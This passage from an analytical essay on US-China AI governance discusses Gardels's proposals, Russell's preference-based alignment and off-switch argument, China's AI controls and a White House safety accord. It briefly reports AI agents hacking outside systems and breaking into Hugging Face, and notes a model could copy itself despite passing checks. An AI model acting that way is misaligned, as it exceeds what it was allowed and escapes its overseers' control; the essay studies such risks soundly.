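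This also limits what a no-surprise rule can do. While Alibaba is training a model, it can give notice, and Beijing can require it to. After publication, neither Washington nor Beijing could keep track of 180,000 derivatives, let alone announce them. Both governments have to act before the company posts the weights, so a useful rule would have to cover publication as well as training, which Gardels does not propose.

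### Does an even race help?

Gardels concludes that the race is "neck and neck", which makes this the best time to agree on common guardrails. "Close" would be more accurate, since his sources disagree on whether the race is even. Ng said American closed models were still ahead, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, considered the open GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. Graylin says the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three.

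The essay also repeats Schmidt's no-surprise proposal without dating it. When Schmidt made it, he thought China was about two years behind, so he evidently did not consider parity a condition. He soon changed his estimate, telling a Harvard audience in November 2024 that the United States was falling behind, as Mao and Patel (2024) reported for The Harvard Crimson. The following March, he and two co-authors warned that a "Manhattan Project" for AI could backfire, according to Nolan (2025) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. By December he was arguing in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025) that America could keep its lead only by competing on all fronts. If someone with his access can revise his estimate that far in six months, the two governments probably know little about each other's progress, which is a good argument for the no-surprise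 rule.

Parity does remove one obstacle to a deal on the pace of AI. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves China permanently second, and a deal between equals would not do that. Nuclear arms control fits this pattern, since the superpowers first limited their missiles in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had caught up.

Schmidt's own work contains a counterexample. In October 2026 he published an article in Foreign Affairs with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford. Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) carries part of it in Chinese translation in *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*. The three recall that when Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, it made its existing fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914 as the two countries raced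 to arm.

The two cases may differ in how much a small lead mattered. A few dozen extra missiles would not have saved either superpower from destruction in 1972, but a few extra battleships could win a war at sea. Some people expect that the first company to build human-level AI will secure lasting dominance for its country. On that view, AI is like the battleships, and a close race is the worst time to slow down. Graylin thinks the race has no finish line, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Both countries can safely give notice of training if he is right, but otherwise Gardels is asking for it when agreement is hardest to reach.

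A close race also leaves less time for safety work. By Schmidt's 2024 estimate, American companies could have spent a year on safety and still been ahead. With a lead of two or three months, they cannot. This makes a common rule more valuable, but it also increases the benefit of secretly breaking it.

Graylin describes the choice with two games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so promises change nothing. In a stag hunt, two hunters together can catch a stag that feeds both for a month, while either alone can catch a hare that lasts a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Counting a month as four weeks, the stag is the better bet if a hunter thinks the other is more than 25% likely to come. Advance notice of training could raise the odds that far.

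He thinks commercial AI resembles a repeated stag hunt, but concedes that national security is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation lasts only if each side can see and punish a breach. A rule about frontier training would largely be a matter of national security. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts the lack of trust and proposes shared warning signs with enforceable brakes.

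### Whose race is it?

Some critics doubt that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main plan for AI concentrates on using AI across the economy and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. American companies have cited China to resist regulation. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests before release warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

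Transformer counts Schmidt among the people who shaped this story because his commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The story has also caused problems in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said an American plan that opened with a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails to argue their case.

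Gardels writes of a "code-war", but he argues for restraint. If Transformer is right, American companies would send most of the notices his rule requires. But the evidence for Transformer's view is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) all say they want to build human-level AI, though they spend far less on it than American companies do.

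Another complaint is that two powers would be settling matters that affect everyone. Vashistha (2026) writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI "is built, tested, and governed". Schmidt and his co-authors are harsher, describing two AI empires that draw minerals from Congo and Indonesia and pay workers in Kenya and the Philippines a few dollars an hour to label data. Other countries build services on models whose owners could raise the price or withdraw access overnight.

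A no-surprise rule would not entitle any of these countries to receive the notices. That is awkward for Gardels, because his planetary realism is supposed to serve everyone. He could defend the rule as a first step, since companies in two countries train nearly all the strongest models, but the notices would later have to go to a wider body like the one the Venice scientists proposed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

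As late as June 2026, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an AI incident alert system. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed to the system and to a regular dialogue. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also agreed on a memorandum about crisis communications between their militaries, but saw no major breakthroughs.

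When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement touches on one of the dangers Schmidt raised in 2024. But neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

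None of this amounts to a no-surprise rule. The incident channel lets one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but does not oblige either to announce a training run or the release of an open model. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, eight years before they agreed to announce some of their missile tests. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, defends starting small. He thinks the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, but warns that rules limited to what both accept today could become obsolete as the technology changes.

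## Whose values, and who has the authority to control AI

Two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on how people should live. A common standard for how AI should behave is harder because it depends on somebody's idea of good behavior. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, published in April 2024, Gardels asked which values people mean when they demand, as many do, that engineers align powerful AI with human values. He thinks no single conception of the good life suits all times and peoples, so engineers have no universal set of values to work from.

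Gardels's main example is the contrast between Silicon Valley and China. He sees a libertarian belief in the sovereign individual in Silicon Valley, and quotes an early OpenAI mission statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". He thinks the Chinese view is that people are embedded in a community, which he traces to Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought. As evidence, he cites a 2023 order from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, that required AI output to embody "core socialist values" and contain nothing that subverts state power or undermines national unity.

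The claim goes further than this evidence supports. A company's mission statement is an aspiration that its managers can drop, while the Chinese text is a regulation. A ban on subverting state power reflects what the Chinese government wants, which may have little to do with Confucius or with what Chinese users would choose. The Party's official list of core socialist values even includes freedom, equality and the rule of law. The rules also cover training data. Ge Chen, a legal expert cited by Lawfare, explains that developers must in effect exclude whatever the Party considers politically sensitive.

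Gardels asked the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would stop China's models from reflecting reality accurately. Lee replied that each culture will censor different things: China may suppress criticism of the Party, the West has a "woke" censorship of speech about race and gender, and Islamic countries will forbid blasphemy against the Prophet Muhammad. His reply doesn't answer the question about accuracy, and it treats social pressure and state orders as the same thing. An American company that finds its rivals' models too timid about race can release a blunter one, but no Chinese company can lawfully offer the public a model that discusses Tiananmen freely.

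Gardels calls each of these zones a *Grossraum*, or "great cultural space". The word has an awkward history, since the German jurist Carl Schmitt used it in 1939 for a region where one great power dominates and excludes outside powers.

Values differ within the West too. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told The New York Times that American models shape how people understand the world, and that French and American values differ in "subtle but important ways". Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because Mistral competes with those models, but his point is reasonable. Gardels concludes that aligning AI with universal values must mean recognizing many particular ones.

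In *After The AI Revolution*, another Noema essay, Dreyer says the two countries differ in what they use AI for. China's planners want it to diagnose patients in villages without doctors and tutor children who have too few teachers, while Americans push at the frontier of knowledge without needing a reason. But Dreyer says few people in the Trump administration, Silicon Valley or China's planning apparatus ask what a flourishing human life is. If Dreyer is right, neither country is building AI around a conception of the good life, and Gardels may be giving both too much credit.

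### Stuart Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, who helped convene the Venice meeting later that year, thought Gardels was attacking a position that nobody held. In a reply that Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell said he knew of no one working on alignment who planned to install a single set of values in a machine. He considers "putting in values" dangerous, because engineers are unlikely to get them exactly right and a mistake could be catastrophic.

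Russell favors the term "preferences", by which he means how much a person would like anything, "from pizza to paradise". A machine would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and would treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. It could in principle keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

A machine's uncertainty about its owner's preferences matters for safety. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first, and the owner stops it whenever the action would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A machine designed to satisfy its owner's preferences should therefore ask and let the owner switch it off. A machine certain of those preferences would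 gain nothing by asking. The argument assumes that the owner can tell a good action from a bad one, which gets harder as machines do things that people don't understand.

Russell illustrates conflicts between people with a simple utilitarian AI, which picks whichever action satisfies the most preferences in total. Its actions would reflect the supposed communitarian values of Chinese people when only they were affected, and the supposed individualism of Americans when only they were. Actions that affect both groups require trade-offs, and Russell points out that this is true whether the United Nations, Microsoft or God makes the choice.

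A machine can serve people with different values without anyone first deciding which values are right, which answers Gardels on the engineering. The political problem remains because the machine sometimes has to add preferences together. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if every person counts equally and cares equally strongly, Chinese preferences would prevail in any dispute that divides the two nations. No American president would accept that. The Communist Party would also object, because it does not let the preferences of individual citizens overrule its own. Counting individuals one by one is itself a fairly Western moral position.

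Preferences also depend on what people know. A machine that studied users of a censored internet would learn preferences that the censors had helped to form. Russell himself says a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious belief "every time". Adding up preferences would not guarantee this, because enough believers could outweigh one victim, so somebody has to build that value into the machine.

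Today's commercial chatbots do not follow Russell's design. A developer typically trains one model on its own guidelines and on the ratings of hired workers, then offers it worldwide. Gardels's question about whose values a model carries applies better to these chatbots than to Russell's proposed machine.

### Red lines without a shared idea of the good life

Russell's most useful remark for diplomacy is that "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma". People who disagree about censorship, religion and the family can all oppose an AI system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, even if their reasons differ. This is how Chinese and Western scientists could sign a common list of red lines a month before Gardels published his essay on Babel.

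The list of red lines was probably easier to agree on because it protects whoever controls an AI system. One red line forbids an AI to deceive its own creators, but a chatbot whose creators trained it to mislead users about Tiananmen does not cross it. Another forbids an AI to seek power for itself, but does not stop a government from increasing its own power by using an obedient AI to track dissidents. An American company and the Communist Party can both accept such limits without giving up anything they value.

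The United States and China can agree on red lines without agreeing on the good life, as long as the lines cover only machines escaping human control and weapons that everyone fears. The agreement would break down if either side wanted to add a red line about what governments may do with AI to their own citizens. Each country also has to enforce the lines at home, and in 2026 Gardels argued that only China has an institution able to do it.

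### Why Gardels thinks China will rule AI

Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, uses "rule" to mean govern. He is not predicting that China will build the best models or win the race. His argument, published on 22 September, has five steps:

1. Power has decayed. Gardels starts from Moisés Naím, who wrote in 2013 that power had become "easier to get, harder to use—and easier to lose".
2. China is an exception. The Communist Party's authority remains intact, so power there is hard for others to get, easy to use and nearly impossible to lose.
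3. In open societies, nobody can turn warnings into action. Scientists and popes have appealed in vain, the public feels helpless, and legislators are slow. People suspect that technology executives who ask for regulation want a cartel, and Trump dismisses the worries as a "hoax".
4. No Western institution can therefore impose control on AI systems that have shown they can escape their confines. The best hope is that the companies slow down by themselves.
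5. The Chinese government can impose control and is doing so. It equates aligning AI with humans and aligning AI with the Party, and it will stop any machine that threatens the Party's dominance.

The exception in step 2 is Gardels's own. In *The End of Power*, Naím (2013) described a worldwide decay of power in which small challengers can "topple tyrants" and dislodge monopolies. Events since then mostly support Gardels, because Xi has concentrated power and abolished the limit on his terms as president. But Nepali Times' *Can democracy survive AI*, which also describes the Party's consolidation of power, predicts that the spread of AI will make both tightly closed and very open societies relatively more fragile.

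Step 4 is too strong. The White House's temporary ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that an American government can control a frontier model when it wants to. It has not consistently wanted to, but an election or a disaster could change that faster than either could rebuild a decayed state.

### What China's security minister fears

Gardels's main evidence for step 5 is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the internet regulator's journal. Chen names six risks, which Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) both summarize:

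- **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. Chen warns that "hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors cheaply and on a large scale.
- **Cyberattacks.** Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber are his examples of models that make it faster to find weaknesses in software and write malware. He does not allege that anyone has used them against China.
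- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to gather data, and careless Chinese users paste sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- **Foreign technology controls.** Some countries restrict access to advanced equipment in the name of national security.
- **Social governance.** Algorithms now make decisions about people's lives, and AI is developing faster than laws and ethical standards.
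- **War.** Algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective a strike is.

Western governments have issued a similar warning about cyberattacks. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Both sides fear AI-enabled cyberattacks, which makes such attacks a promising subject for a red line.

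Most of the list is about protecting the Chinese state from its enemies. The danger in Gardels's step 4, a system that escapes human control, is not one of the six headings. A day later, the internet regulator named "loss of control" as a core risk in a new version of its AI governance framework, but Martin points out that the framework is guidance, not law. Chen also calls AI an "international public good". The scientists at Ditchley and Venice used a similar phrase when talking about safety, but Chen is arguing for wider access to the technology.

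### How far the Party's control reaches

China requires public AI services to undergo review and registration, and the United States does not. China's requirement is close to what the Venice scientists wanted every country to adopt. But the review would come too late to stop a system that escaped while a company was still testing it.

Chen's own account is less confident than Gardels's. He says the pace of AI makes effective regulation difficult, and he asks for specific laws, a monitoring platform and better coordination among departments. Gardels finds much the same failings in Western legislatures. They are easier to fix where one party controls the government, but China evidently hasn't fixed them yet, since Chen is still asking for these measures.

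The Chinese government is supposed to restrain AI, but it also wants to develop it further. In Cowhig's (2026) English translation, Chen calls AI "a strategic industry", with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. Rao (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed American calls to slow development at about the same time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a pattern in which the Party tightens ideological control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Party gave companies more freedom so that they could catch up. If the pattern holds, China's control over AI depends partly on its position in the race with the United States, and an American breakthrough could weaken that control.

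Political authority over AI also does not provide the technical means to control it. The Party can close a data center, forbid a training run or jail an executive. But it cannot make an advanced system safe by ordering engineers to do so, because nobody yet knows how, according to the Venice scientists, many of them Chinese. Ideological alignment is a different and easier problem. A company can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain topics and check its answers against a list. But a model could pass all those checks and still copy itself to another computer if a task required it.

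A government also has to hear about problems in time. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new virus. With that in mind, an engineer in Shenzhen who notices a model behaving strangely may hesitate to report it. American companies can ignore warnings too, but The New York Times was able to report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

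Even complete control inside China would leave people elsewhere exposed. Beijing cannot control the open models that Chinese companies publish once anyone has downloaded them, and Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* notes that people abroad use Chinese tools for malicious purposes that the state regulates against at home. American control is also incomplete. Martin describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that used Claude, an American model, to find unknown flaws in a major security product.

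The Party also does not intend to protect everyone. An AI system that attacked a neighboring country's critical infrastructure on the Party's command would be perfectly aligned with the Party. Chen did not mention China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies, but leaked documents appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing such attacks.

Gardels's earlier work gives another reason for doubt. In 2024 he called the Party's authority vulnerable when it clings to an outdated story, but two years later he considers its power nearly impossible to lose. He could reconcile these views by saying that the Party is strong now but brittle in the long run, and that may well be right. But control over AI has to last as long as the technology does, and few things are likelier than AI to change people's circumstances.

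### What the United States did next

A week after Gardels's essay appeared, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed on protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

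Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which is close to what Gardels had predicted in step 4. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The accord allows for future laws but does not require any.

In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that missed a deadline would not break the law.

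Auditors that a company chooses and pays can still be useful if somebody supervises them. American companies have long hired their own financial auditors. After Enron's auditor failed to stop the company's fraud, Congress set up a public board in 2002 to inspect the profession. AI auditors have no such board yet. Their task is also harder, because accountants agree on what a correct balance sheet looks like and AI auditors have no comparable standard.

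California took a more forceful step on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state alleges that an attack in July by the company's agents, which broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI could decline to join the accord, but it cannot opt out of the lawsuit, and a court can award damages and order a company to change what it does. The case could take years, and the state may lose. Still, the lawsuit is more consistent with Gardels's older view that California can act when Washington will not than with the claim that no Western institution has the authority to act.

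Authority in the United States is divided among courts, states, federal agencies and Congress. This makes the government slow to act, which is a serious fault when AI moves so fast. It also means that one official's belief that AI risk is a hoax does not by itself determine policy. In China, a similar mistake by Xi could go uncorrected for much longer.

### Spheres of influence

On 19 November the leaders of China, the United States and Russia met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. Wählisch (2026) writes in *Shenzhen summit shows the power the US, China and Russia wield* that they made broad pledges on UN reform, energy, nuclear risks and the International Criminal Court. In *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, published the day after the summit, Gardels argued that pundits who dismissed the meeting as a photo-op had missed its symbolic importance. In his view, it showed that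 "spheres of influence accommodating each other" have replaced a rules-based order.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at the Crimean resort of Yalta in 1945 to discuss the postwar order. Sun (2026), in *Shenzhen Is Not Yalta*, warns that the comparison with Yalta may mislead because the three were wartime allies.

Gardels also supports his view of Chinese capacity with a story about high-speed rail. When Xi visited California in 2012, Governor Brown asked whether China might help finance the state's bullet train, but the Chinese terms proved too tough. By 2026 China had built 30,000 miles of high-speed line, and California had yet to open any. This is good evidence that the Chinese state can use its power to finish projects that stall under an American government. But engineers already knew how to build a fast railway, and they do not yet know how to control a very capable AI.

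Spheres of influence would address the problem in the Babel essay fairly well. Each power could let its own models reflect its own values and leave the others alone, which is roughly what Kai-Fu Lee expected. But smaller countries would be worse off. France, for example, would probably fall within the American sphere and depend on American models, which Mensch wants to avoid.

Spheres of influence would do much less for safety. A cyberattack by an escaped AI agent can spread from one sphere to another, and so can an open model or a pathogen designed with its help. Gardels proposed Gaiapolitik in 2024 because some dangers cross borders. Great powers that agree to stay out of each other's affairs would have less reason to ask what happens in each other's laboratories. Accommodation might still help a little, since governments that feel secure at home may find it easier to share warnings.

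The supply of chips is also hard to divide. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those that American AI companies depend on, and China claims the island as its own. Dreyer considers an attack on the island's chip plants far-fetched, but any settlement by spheres of influence would have to specify whose sphere Taiwan is in.
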